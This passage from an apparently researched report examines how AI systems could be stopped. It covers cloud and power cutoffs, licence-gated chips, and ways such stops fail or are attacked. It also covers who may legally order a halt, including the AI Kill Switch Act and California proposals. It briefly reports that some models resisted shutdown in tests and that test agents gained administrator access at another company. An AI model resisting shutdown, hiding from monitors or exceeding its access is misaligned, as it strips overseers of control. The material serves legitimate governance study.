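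*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 ways of controlling AI through the hardware it runs on. One is suspending a customer's cloud account, which providers can do today and often do. But a customer can move to a provider in another country or divide the work among several providers, and no provider can suspend machines that a company owns.

Providers also have to know which accounts to suspend. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. It also looks for models in training, so it may miss an agent that is running but not being trained.

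Cutting the power works quickly only if someone at the data centre does it. Data centres have batteries and generators to keep working when the grid fails. If a regulator told the electricity company to cut the supply, the computers might still be running the next day.

### When copies leave the data centre

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, MIRI researchers Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) list the technical measures that governments would need for a halt. They consider it relatively straightforward to shut down an AI system that runs only in data centres, but they are not sure that anyone could shut down one that has spread widely across personal computers.

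Before anyone can stop an AI agent, they have to find the machines it runs on. This is easier if investigators can trace its internet address to a few data centres. If many copies are running on home computers or on a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, Barnett and colleagues think that tracking them all down could be effectively impossible. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants advised the US president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They too found that they needed to establish who or what was behind the attack.

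As Code Red showed, a few missed copies can undo a stop if they are able to multiply. Suppose a stop halts a share *s* of the copies and the survivors double in number every *d* days. If nobody does anything else, the number is back where it started after

d × log₂(1 / (1 − s)) days.

If a stop halts 90% of the copies, the rest must double about 3.3 times to return to the original number. After a 99% stop they must double about 6.6 times, and after a 99.9% stop about 10 times. If the remaining copies double once a day, even the 99.9% stop gains only about ten days, which people would have to spend blocking the routes by which the copies spread.

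Barnett and colleagues also rate how ready each measure is. They see no technical obstacle to tracking shipments of AI chips, inspecting data centres or installing controls there. They give their lowest rating to restricting ordinary computers, which means that there are not even working prototypes. They want governments to begin tracking chips soon, because the task gets harder as more chips are distributed.

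Another of their measures would gather AI chips into a few registered data centres. A stop would then reach more chips, but an accident or hostile government action at one centre could also halt more of them.

### Models that anyone can download

Nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. The weights fit in a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model without contacting the developer or using an account that the developer could suspend. The developer can delete the file from its website, but that only prevents new downloads from there.

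In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week, someone had posted the weights where anyone could download them. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but other copies kept circulating.

The size of a model limits where people can run it. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in half a byte, needs about 500 gigabytes of memory. Few people own a machine with that much memory, so many users will rent one from a cloud provider, which could suspend them. A model with 8 billion weights needs about 4 gigabytes and can run on a laptop. The copies hardest to reach therefore tend to be less capable, although small models keep improving.

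Barnett and colleagues mention two possible technical remedies: models that run only on particular hardware, and models that users cannot retrain for dangerous purposes. They give both remedies their lowest readiness rating. Limiting the release of dangerous models needs no new technology, but it works only if it happens before the weights are public.

A stop that reached downloaded models could also take away tools that people need to deal with an emergency. In July 2026, Hugging Face's defenders relied on an open-weight model after commercial AI services had refused to help. They would have lost that model if someone had halted all capable models that week.

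### Robots that carry their own model

Some robots send camera images to a data centre and wait for instructions. Others compute on board, because a walking robot may fall if an instruction arrives late and because reception is poor in many places where robots work. In June 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics On-Device, a model that runs on the robot itself.

A cloud stop has no effect on a robot that runs its model on board, because the robot doesn't need the cloud to operate. It will carry on until it finishes its task, its battery runs down or someone presses its stop button. The maker could send the robot its own stop command, but only if the robot is online and its software accepts such commands.

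Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* that an attacker with advanced AI might one day turn millions of robots against people through a single software update. They suggest, among other measures, requiring mobile robots to have a radio receiver for shutdown signals. A robot that received the signal would go to a safe place and wait for repair, with avoiding people as its first priority and avoiding critical infrastructure as its second. A drone with nowhere to land would need somewhere to crash without killing anyone.

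With receivers like these, police could stop nearby robots without knowing who made them, but attackers could use the receivers too. Vermeer and colleagues therefore suggest that robots accept wireless signals only from authorised sources, and install software updates only through a cable at an approved charging station. Requiring a cable would make a mass hijacking harder, but it would also delay fixes. If each robot charges once a day, a fix takes about a day to reach the whole fleet.

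They also advise makers to leave out computing power that a robot doesn't need for its work. A robot without the chips to run a large model would have to use one in the cloud, so a cloud stop would work on it. But the robot would also stall whenever it lost its connection, as the robotaxis in Wuhan may have done.

### Three last resorts

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, published by the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examines three options the United States might have for acting alone and at short notice against a catastrophically dangerous AI that had spread around the world. The study leaves out local measures such as cutting power to data centres.

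A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the ground produces an **electromagnetic pulse**, which causes sudden high voltages in wires and can destroy electronics. At full strength, the pulse would induce 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long. But a windowless building with metal walls reduces the pulse to about a tenth of its strength, and data centres may be well shielded.

Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. The pulses might also wreck power grids while a shielded AI kept running, so people would lose the equipment they needed to fight it.

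**An internet shutdown.** Vermeer considers three ways to do this:

- The largest network companies could stop announcing which addresses they can reach, which would make nearly the whole internet unreachable. Most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI might find routes through smaller networks.
- The operators of the root servers, which help computers translate website names into numeric addresses, could shut them down. Nine of the twelve operators have their headquarters in the United States, so Vermeer thinks this may be more practical. But other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would fail only after about a day, and an AI that knew the numeric addresses wouldn't need them.
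- Crews could disconnect undersea cables and the sites where networks exchange traffic. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange sites and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private lines would still work.

A shutdown would also disrupt banks, public safety services and traffic control. The AI would still be running on the machines it had reached, and the people trying to remove it would have to coordinate without the internet.

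Vermeer discusses two kinds of **AI tools** for fighting a rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needed. A "hunter/killer" AI would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. It could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to steal its computing power. But the hunter might need so much freedom to win that people could lose control of it too. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but they are highly speculative.

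He concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable. Countries that had planned together could instead take many local measures quickly, with less damage. His conclusion applies to an AI that has already spread across the world and can act against those trying to stop it. Stopping ten thousand payment agents in known places is much easier.

### Chips that stop unless someone renews their licence

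On many trains, the driver has to keep pressing a pedal or a button, and the train brakes if the driver collapses and lets go. An AI chip could work similarly, running only while someone keeps giving it permission.

Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed built-in controls for AI chips in *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes one such control, a licence that works like a temporary password and unlocks a set amount of computing. When the chip has used up that amount, it shuts down or slows down until its owner gets a new licence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that an outside authority decide whether to renew licences, so that it could pause large AI projects by refusing renewal.

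Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, explains why a command is not enough. Nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips that are in unknown places, shielded from radio signals and disconnected from the internet. He would instead build thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, into each chip. Each block would control some simple function that the chip cannot do without:

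1. When the chip is switched on, every block has an allowance of zero and keeps its function turned off.
2. The block generates a random number and sends it to the licensing authority, probably through the chip's owner.
3. The authority signs the number with a secret key and returns it as a licence.
4. The block checks the signature and, if it is genuine, increases its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up part of the allowance. When none is left, the block turns its function off again.

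Each licence is valid only for a particular random number, so nobody can reuse an old one. The blocks check signatures with a public key, so a thief who takes a chip apart won't find a secret key in it. According to Petrie, 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. To use a chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of its blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

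No such chip exists yet, and Ansari says off-switches of this kind need research and development. He reports that Aarne and his co-authors estimated that controls on chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread. If chip makers had started in late 2026, the controls would be widespread some time between 2032 and 2034. Ansari warns that this may be too late. Governments could impose such a design fairly easily now, because only a few companies make advanced chips, but that may change.

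Chips sold earlier would keep working without a licence. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every 10 months. If that continued and every new chip had security blocks, the old chips would provide half of the total after 10 months and about 6% after 40, though they could still run anything they had run before.

Petrie's earlier design, in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), would be quicker to introduce. It puts the licence check in firmware, the software built into a chip. Some existing chips could support it within a year, but someone with the right equipment and physical access might bypass it. It might appeal to chip makers if it let them sell to customers that export rules now exclude.

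### What happens when messages fail

If a network fails, a system that waits for a stop command keeps running, but a chip that needs a renewable licence halts when the licence expires. The chip cannot distinguish the authority's refusal to renew from a broken cable.

Suppose a full licence lasts *L* hours and the chip tops it up every *R* hours. The chip then always has between *L* − *R* and *L* hours left. It survives any network failure shorter than *L* − *R*, but it also keeps running for at least that long after a refusal:

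| Full licence | Topped up | Network failure it always survives | Time from refusal to halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | Every hour | Up to 1 hour | 1 to 2 hours |
| 2 days | Every 12 hours | Up to 36 hours | 36 to 48 hours |
| 7 days | Every day | Up to 6 days | 6 to 7 days |

A longer licence prevents more accidental halts but delays every intended one. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or even couriers carrying storage devices as a backup. Licences that long would be too slow for an emergency like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents gained administrator access at Hugging Face in less than 13 hours, but would suit a long moratorium better. A regulator could also send commands to the data centres it knows about and rely on licences for chips it cannot find.

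The times in the table are for chips running at full speed. Petrie's blocks count operations instead of hours, so an owner who expected a refusal could run the chips at half speed and make the licence last twice as long.

A power cut makes accidental halts more likely. In Petrie's main design, a chip loses its whole allowance when switched off. If a data centre lost power and its connection at the same time, it couldn't restart until someone delivered new licences, even if the authority wanted it to run. Ansari describes a gentler design that would let a chip without a licence run at 1% of its normal speed. That speed would be nearly useless for training a large model, but it might be enough to save records and shut other equipment down safely.

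A faulty security block could also halt a chip. Although an attacker has to defeat most of the blocks, a fault in just one may make the chip's results wrong. If each of 10,000 blocks had a one-in-a-million chance of failing, about 1% of chips would have a faulty block. Petrie expects chip makers to control this risk as they do in other parts of a chip. But a design error would affect every chip with that design, and an update could not change hardwired circuits.

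### Attacks on the stop itself

A safety system can be a valuable target for attackers. In 2017, attackers worked their way through a Saudi plant's network and installed the Triton malware on its safety controllers, made by Schneider Electric. The controllers had a physical key that could block reprogramming, but someone had left the key in the position that allowed it.

According to a US indictment unsealed in 2022, the attackers wanted the plant to be able to run unsafely while appearing normal. But their software caused a fault, and the safety system shut the plant down twice. Investigators looking into the shutdowns then found the malware. The attack failed partly because the controllers were designed to halt the plant when something went wrong inside them.

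An attacker can therefore forge an order to halt every agent, which would be obvious within minutes, or disable the stop, which people may not notice until they need it. Some AI models have also resisted shutdown in tests, so agents should have no access to the controls that stop them.

A thief who stole the authority's secret key for chip licences could issue unlimited licences and make the off-switch useless. Someone who destroyed every copy of the key would disable the chips permanently. Keeping more copies protects against destruction but gives thieves more places to steal it from. Petrie proposes requiring several independent parties to act together before anyone could use the key, and using different keys for different batches of chips.

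Those parties could be governments. Ansari points out that nobody has built such a system and that its designers would have to decide what happens if one party doesn't respond. He also expects many countries to object to any arrangement that lets a single authority disable their chips from abroad.

### Drills

The five-minute shutdowns that ControlAI proposes would at least show whether the stop works. ControlAI compares them to the test messages that it says are sent every hour to keep the hotline between Washington and Moscow ready for use.

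The value of drills depends on how often they take place. Suppose a stop develops a hidden fault once every five years on average, and each drill reveals any fault so that someone can repair it. With *λ* faults a year and *τ* years between drills, the chance that the stop is broken at a random moment is about *λτ*/2 when *λτ* is small. Drills every six months give 0.2 × 0.5 / 2, or 5%. Monthly drills reduce that to less than 1%. If nobody ever tests the stop, it has a 63% chance of breaking within five years.

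Engineers at process plants can test some shutdown valves without halting production by closing them partway to check that they aren't stuck. An AI company could similarly halt a random 1% of its agents each week. This would test the stop mechanism often and disrupt few customers. It wouldn't show whether the mechanism can halt every agent at once, so the company would still need an occasional full drill.

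A drill can also show which systems a stop fails to reach, but only if the organisers know those systems exist. If a registered company's service stays online during the five minutes, regulators can see that and impose the penalty ControlAI wants. But they wouldn't notice if a hundred firms kept using downloaded agents to pay their bills.

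## Who may order a stop, and on what evidence

Even a stop that can reach every copy of a system is useless if nobody has the authority to order it, or if the person with that authority waits too long for proof. Governments have had to choose between ordering a stop and waiting for more proof with aircraft and, since June 2026, with AI models.

### Grounding the 737 MAX

On October 29, 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Suspicion soon fell on MCAS, a program that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told pilots how to respond and let the 737 MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In December, FAA analysts estimated that, without a fix, the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of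 the fleet.

The second 737 MAX crash was on March 10, 2019, when an Ethiopian Airlines flight went down soon after take-off, killing 157 people. China and Europe grounded the model within two days, but on the evening of March 12 the FAA still saw "no basis" for doing so. The FAA grounded it the next day, citing evidence from the crash site and refined satellite data, which suggested that the two flights had behaved alike.

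Nobody had yet established the cause of the second crash. The regulators that acted first had less evidence than the FAA had on March 13, but they thought two similar crashes of a new aircraft within five months were enough. A grounded aircraft is safe and airlines can fly other models, so under the break-even rule a fairly weak suspicion can justify a grounding.

The FAA took much longer to lift the order than to issue it, letting the aircraft return on November 18, 2020, 20 months after grounding it. Airlines first had to install software that compares two sensors, separate some wiring and retrain their pilots. Other regulators decided for themselves. Europe's regulator cleared the aircraft in January 2021, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023.

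### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. Perez explains that it was the same model as Mythos 5, which only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers could use. Fable 5 had additional classifiers that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

The order came three days later and barred even Anthropic's own foreign employees from using the two models. It led the company to withdraw both models from everyone, with 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down.

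The government's evidence was a demonstration of a way around the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". The government has not published the order or stated its legal basis.

The government loosened its restrictions on Mythos in late June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, 19 days after the order, once Anthropic had blocked the demonstrated method.

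Both stops came before anyone had settled the facts, which is probably unavoidable in an emergency. But the aviation regulators had two crashes as evidence, and the FAA published the repairs it required. Outsiders could not examine the evidence against Fable 5, so they still cannot tell whether withdrawing it prevented any harm.

That summer the government also asked OpenAI, without ordering it, to postpone the release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI complied under protest. The request relied on voluntary agreements between AI companies and the government. A presidential order signed a week before the Fable 5 directive had assigned AI security tasks to five senior officials without putting any of them in charge. According to Perez, none of the five was involved in stopping Anthropic's models.

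### What was missing when nobody stopped the system

Perez's study of about 1,400 AI incidents also shows what keeps people from stopping a system. The incidents date from 2003 to 2026 and come from the AI Incident Database, which a nonprofit runs. Two models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified them separately.

Perez found no stop in 972 of the 1,213 incidents he kept, or about 80%, counting only stops that interrupted a harm under way. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a Californian shopping mall knocked into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but Perez counted the incident as having no stop. The 80% is not a rate of negligence, because many of the 972 harms may have been over before anyone could have reacted.

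Institutions were responsible for most of the 241 stops:

- Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, as Microsoft did in 2016 when its chatbot Tay began producing racist messages.
- Government agencies ordered 58 stops.
- Courts ordered 41.
- Platforms and cloud providers cut off 34 systems.
- A technical cutoff inside the system worked in only 32 cases.

Where nobody stopped the system, someone could have done so with existing means and powers in 340 cases. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but something was missing. Perez sorted these by whether the missing element was a legal or institutional power to stop the system or the technology to do it:

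| Kind of harm | Power missing | Technology missing | Share lacking the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

His example of a missing power to order a stop is COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. American courts kept using its scores for years after researchers had documented errors and racial bias. Switching it off would have been easy, but no institution was responsible for reviewing it and deciding whether to suspend it.

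The pattern reverses for systems that act by themselves, where 30 of the 35 cases lacked the technology to carry out a stop. In those 30 cases, an official with full legal authority could have ordered a stop, but nobody could have carried it out. A law for AI agents and robots may therefore have to require a working stop as well as specify who can order one.

However, only six of those 30 cases involved software agents, while 15 involved vehicles and eight involved robots, so they show little about agents that pay bills or answer e-mail. The figures for physical harm are also less about machines than they appear, because 18 of the 51 cases without the technology involved chatbots, mostly over self-harm or bad medical advice.

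The classification is uncertain too. Claude and Codex agreed on what had stopped a system in 80% of cases, but on whether a stop would have been feasible in only 60%. Some agreement happens by chance. Perez reports a measure called Cohen's kappa, which subtracts it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For feasibility, the models agreed 60% of the time, and κ was 0.32. These figures imply that they would have agreed about 41% of the time by chance, so their agreement beyond chance was only about a third of the maximum possible. Perez resolved the disagreements using rules he had mostly fixed in advance. He also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five.

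The share lacking a legal power is large partly because of one of his classification rules. He classed deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps because no duty to remove them worked across borders. They could equally be classed as technical gaps, because nobody can reliably screen such content in advance. At the extreme, if all 236 informational harms were reclassified as technical gaps, the share lacking a legal power would fall from 80% to 43%.

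### What laws already in place provide

Of the forty AI laws, standards, agreements and company policies that Perez surveyed, only seven contain a binding stop requirement:

| Law | Who can order or make the stop | When | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The person overseeing a high-risk system, or the business using it | The business has reason to think the system presents a risk | The running system |
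| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body | The running system |
| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | Developers, providers and state agencies | A serious incident | The running system |
| Korea's Framework Act on AI | The science minister | An investigation has found a breach of safety duties | The practice that breaks the law |
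| China's measures on generative AI (2023) | Regulators | The provider refuses to correct a violation, or the case is serious | The service |
| China's measures on human-like AI (2026) | The provider or regulators | A major security threat, or a refusal to correct a violation | The service |
| California's AI Transparency Act | The company that licensed out the system | A licensee has disabled the labels that identify AI-made content | That licensee's use |

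Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a kill switch. A company that supplies a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must let the person overseeing the system interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar. Public authorities can't press the button themselves. National authorities can order a company to withdraw or recall a system, which can include disabling it, but they normally give the company up to 15 working days to act first.

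The stop button is not yet compulsory. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the duties until December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others.

The European Commission has a separate power over the general-purpose models on which other companies build. It can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is closer to what supporters of an operator-wide stop want, though the AI Act does not require the Commission to check that every copy has stopped running.

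Many of these laws let the company that would lose money from a stop judge whether a system is dangerous. Under the EU Act, a business must suspend its use of a high-risk system if it has reason to think that following the instructions presents a risk. But the supplier writes the instructions, and the business has no independent way to find the risks they omit. Korea's power to act on imminent harm is one of the few that an official can use without first proving that a company broke a rule. However, any agency head can use it, and no single body has the staff or the duty to do so.

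Reporting laws in California and New York don't give officials the power to halt a model. California requires developers of the most capable models to report critical safety incidents to the state, and New York will from January 2027. When there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must tell an authority within 24 hours, but neither law specifies what the authority should do next.

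The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the president and six technology companies signed on September 29, 2026, recommends internal controls and outside audits but contains nothing on stopping a system.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Moran's bill would give one US official the power to order a stop. It covers an AI system only if developing it took more than $100 million of computing power at market prices, and the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions annually and consider how developers release their models' weights, so a later rule could cover some open-weight models.

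Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary would have to require each company to be able to do four things:

- stop the system from producing output;
- cut off its users;
- suspend a particular account or pattern of use;
- shut the system down.

The Secretary would also consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one ability or moving its work to an earlier version, and would have to weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

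An emergency order requires a "covered incident". In the text introduced in Congress, this means that one of the following has occurred:

- Someone or something has sabotaged a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system has done something unintended that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system has hidden an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
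- The system has pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The Secretary would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, then order a response proportionate to the incident. The company would have to carry out the order as soon as practicable, notify users where possible, and confirm that it had complied. It would also have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, which investigators would need to find the cause. Officials could check compliance through audits and inspections.

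A company that fails to keep the required abilities could face a fine of up to $2 million a day, and one that disobeys an emergency order up to $20 million a day. A developer that only just qualifies earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the larger fine would quickly ruin it. But one that earns $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, could afford to disobey for some time. The Secretary would have to hold a hearing before imposing a fine, so the threat might not make a company obey within hours. The Attorney General could also ask a court to intervene.

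A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. Silence would count as a refusal. The company could also petition a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. Asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order, so if a company used its full 48 hours, its system might be offline for a week before it got an answer. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for restarting the system.

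Perez recorded in early October that the bill was before a House subcommittee, with Moran as its only co-sponsor. Unless both houses pass it before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors must reintroduce it. Members of both parties have introduced kill-switch bills, but some Republican senators oppose the idea, according to USA Today. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that Congress had not agreed on any federal framework for AI, which leaves much of AI regulation to the states.

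### California's recommendations

A California bill, S.B. 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and every modified version under their control, and to state in advance when they would do so. It would not have given officials the power to order the shutdown of a running system. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

On November 18, 2026, California Governor Newsom endorsed a stronger measure, which would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. His press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), announced it among recommendations that a state agency had drawn up with four outside experts. Another recommendation would let the state cap the use of AI systems to design their own successors without human input.

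State officials could use the shutdown power when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Developers would have to show beforehand that they can shut their models down, and report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

California's proposal sets a stricter standard of evidence than the federal bill but would let officials act before harm occurs. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relies on the Anadolu Agency's account, reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. Under the federal bill, officials would need to establish only that a listed incident had occurred, but they could not act before then.

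| | Fable 5 directive | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Department | Secretary of Homeland Security | State officials |
| Evidence | A demonstrated way around safeguards | A listed incident has occurred | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control |
| How a company can object | No procedure published | Petition to the Secretary, then an appeals court | Court review, including a request for a temporary injunction |
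| When the stop ends | After Anthropic blocked the demonstrated method | No rule | When the imminent danger has passed |

California officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat. After each order, the state's emergency office would investigate and update its guidance. These rules settle some of the questions about restarting that the federal bill leaves open.

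Under the recommendations, the evidence would come from independent auditors licensed by the state, who would test models throughout development and give regulators their full findings. Rif Saurous of METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the July incident, told a state hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters. The experts therefore suggest that the state consider assigning auditors to companies rather than letting companies choose and hire them.

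None of this is binding. Legislators could propose bills starting December 7, and Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, would probably decide whether to sign them.

### British proposals

Britain had no binding AI law in July 2026. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* reports that a member of Parliament proposed an amendment to forthcoming legislation to create a last-resort power for dealing with the risk of a highly capable AI escaping human control. But TechRadar reported that the government has rejected a kill-switch amendment to its cybersecurity bill.

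A 2002 law gives British ministers powers over exports, which could cover AI software. These powers mainly prevent risky technology from leaving the country, so they would be a poor way to halt a British system that was causing harm in Britain.

### When an order would be justified

The Lawfare article *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, by Klaassen and Frazier (2026), warns that it remains dangerously unclear who would activate a shutdown switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified. They also describe the political pressure to act, citing a September poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development to pause.

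The federal bill gives the Secretary the power to order a stop and lists the measures the Secretary may use. It is weaker on when the Secretary may act, because its four triggers are too broad in some cases and too narrow in others.

The fourth trigger could cover ordinary misbehaviour. An office agent that deletes a colleague's files to free up disk space is arguably pursuing a goal that nobody intended. A stop must be proportionate, so such an incident should not allow the Secretary to shut down a model that millions of people use, but the Secretary would be the first to judge what is proportionate.

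The bill may also not cover the kind of event that inspired it. It excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began in a structured test at OpenAI. The government could argue that the attack left the test when it reached another company's servers, while OpenAI could argue that the agents were still working on their test tasks. A court might need weeks to decide. A clearer exclusion would cover only events that stay inside the test environment.

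The triggers also leave a gap for known flaws that have not yet done serious damage. If the payment agents had cost ten thousand firms a total of $50 million in duplicate payments, the losses would be half the $100 million threshold. The Secretary would have to wait or argue that the payments met another trigger.

Engineers in older industries have clearer signals for when to stop. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues, 2026) points to the automatic safety systems of refineries and chemical plants. Engineers can measure pressure and temperature and agree on a limit before anything goes wrong. No instrument measures loss of control over an AI system, so officials would have to judge it from logs and test results, which the developer usually holds.

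### Who might abuse the power

Critics fear that officials would use a stop to punish a company or favour its rivals, and they have some evidence. In 2026 the Pentagon tried to blacklist Anthropic under a procurement law previously reserved for foreign adversaries such as Huawei, according to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful AI Models*. A federal judge found that this was probably unlawful retaliation for the company's speech.

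That case supports the critics' view that a government may misuse its powers over AI companies. It also shows that a court can restrain the government. But a court can do so only if the company can challenge the order soon enough and the government has to give its reasons. An emergency shutdown allows much less time for either than a purchasing dispute does.

Adam Thierer, the critic from the R Street Institute, also doubts that the power would work. He told Reason that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use the bill to solve a cyber intrusion immediately. The July incident supports his doubt, because officials could not have known which company to give the order to until July 20.

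The sponsors mainly argue that companies have no legal duty to keep a way of shutting down their own systems, and that the government has no clear process for telling them to shut those systems down. Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026) reports that Lieu cited the Mythos and Fable models and the OpenAI incident as reasons for the bill.

The bill contains several checks that the June directive, as far as is publicly known, lacked. The order must match the incident, the Secretary must report to Congress on the evidence behind it, and an appeals court can review the order. But the Secretary who gave the order would also decide whether to reconsider it, and the bill sets no deadline for the report. Adding an independent technical review within a few days and an automatic expiry date would protect companies without delaying the first order.

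Officials can also be too reluctant to use a stop. In December 2018 the FAA had an estimate of how many more times the 737 MAX might crash, but it let the plane keep flying until after the second crash. A congressional inquiry later criticised the agency for weak oversight of Boeing and too much deference to it. Officials could defer in the same way to AI developers that their government relies on for defence or economic growth. Requiring officials to answer credible warnings by a deadline would address this reluctance, which limits on their power alone would not do.

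### Orders that cross borders

A government has legal power mainly over the people, companies and machines in its territory. The 737 MAX still stopped flying almost everywhere, because each country could close its airspace to the plane and an aircraft has to land somewhere. Regulators could also see whether airlines were obeying.

An AI model can serve users in a country where no copy of it is running. The country where its developer is based can therefore stop the model for everyone, while other countries can neither order such a stop nor prevent one. The June directive cut off British users without warning. Mondaq describes the resulting worry that a foreign government can damage Britain's economy by sending a letter to an American company.

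A government can sometimes order a foreign company to act worldwide if the company does business in its territory. In 2017, the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order for Google to remove a firm's websites from its search results in every country. Google then persuaded an American court to block enforcement in the United States. A government that ordered a foreign AI developer to halt a model everywhere could meet the same resistance, particularly if the developer's own government wanted the model to keep running.

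Blocking a foreign service at the border is easier. China's 2023 measures provide for technical action against foreign services that break its rules. But a block protects only the country that imposes it, and does not stop an agent elsewhere from attacking that country's computers through another route. It also does not affect models that people have already downloaded. American officials have been considering whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K3, according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Even a complete American ban would not stop copies running in other countries.

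Stopping both American and Chinese systems would require the two governments to cooperate. Their officials resumed talks on AI in May 2026. Kritski and Almeida (2026) observe in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* that both countries recognise the dangers but neither is willing to slow down, because each fears that restraint would help the other.

Axios reported that in September, after Donald Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Another exchange was due by November.

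A channel set up in advance between Chinese and American officials could save time in an attack like the one in July. Suppose a Chinese bank found that unknown AI agents were breaking into its systems from an American data centre. Chinese officials could alert their American counterparts, who could help trace the agents and ask the developer to halt them. Without the channel, Chinese officials might spend hours finding the right people to contact.

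But a channel for reporting incidents does not give either government power over systems in the other country. The American officials would have to decide whether the warning was genuine, and the Chinese officials might not want to reveal how the bank had detected the agents. If the developer refused to act, the American officials would still need authority under American law to order a stop.
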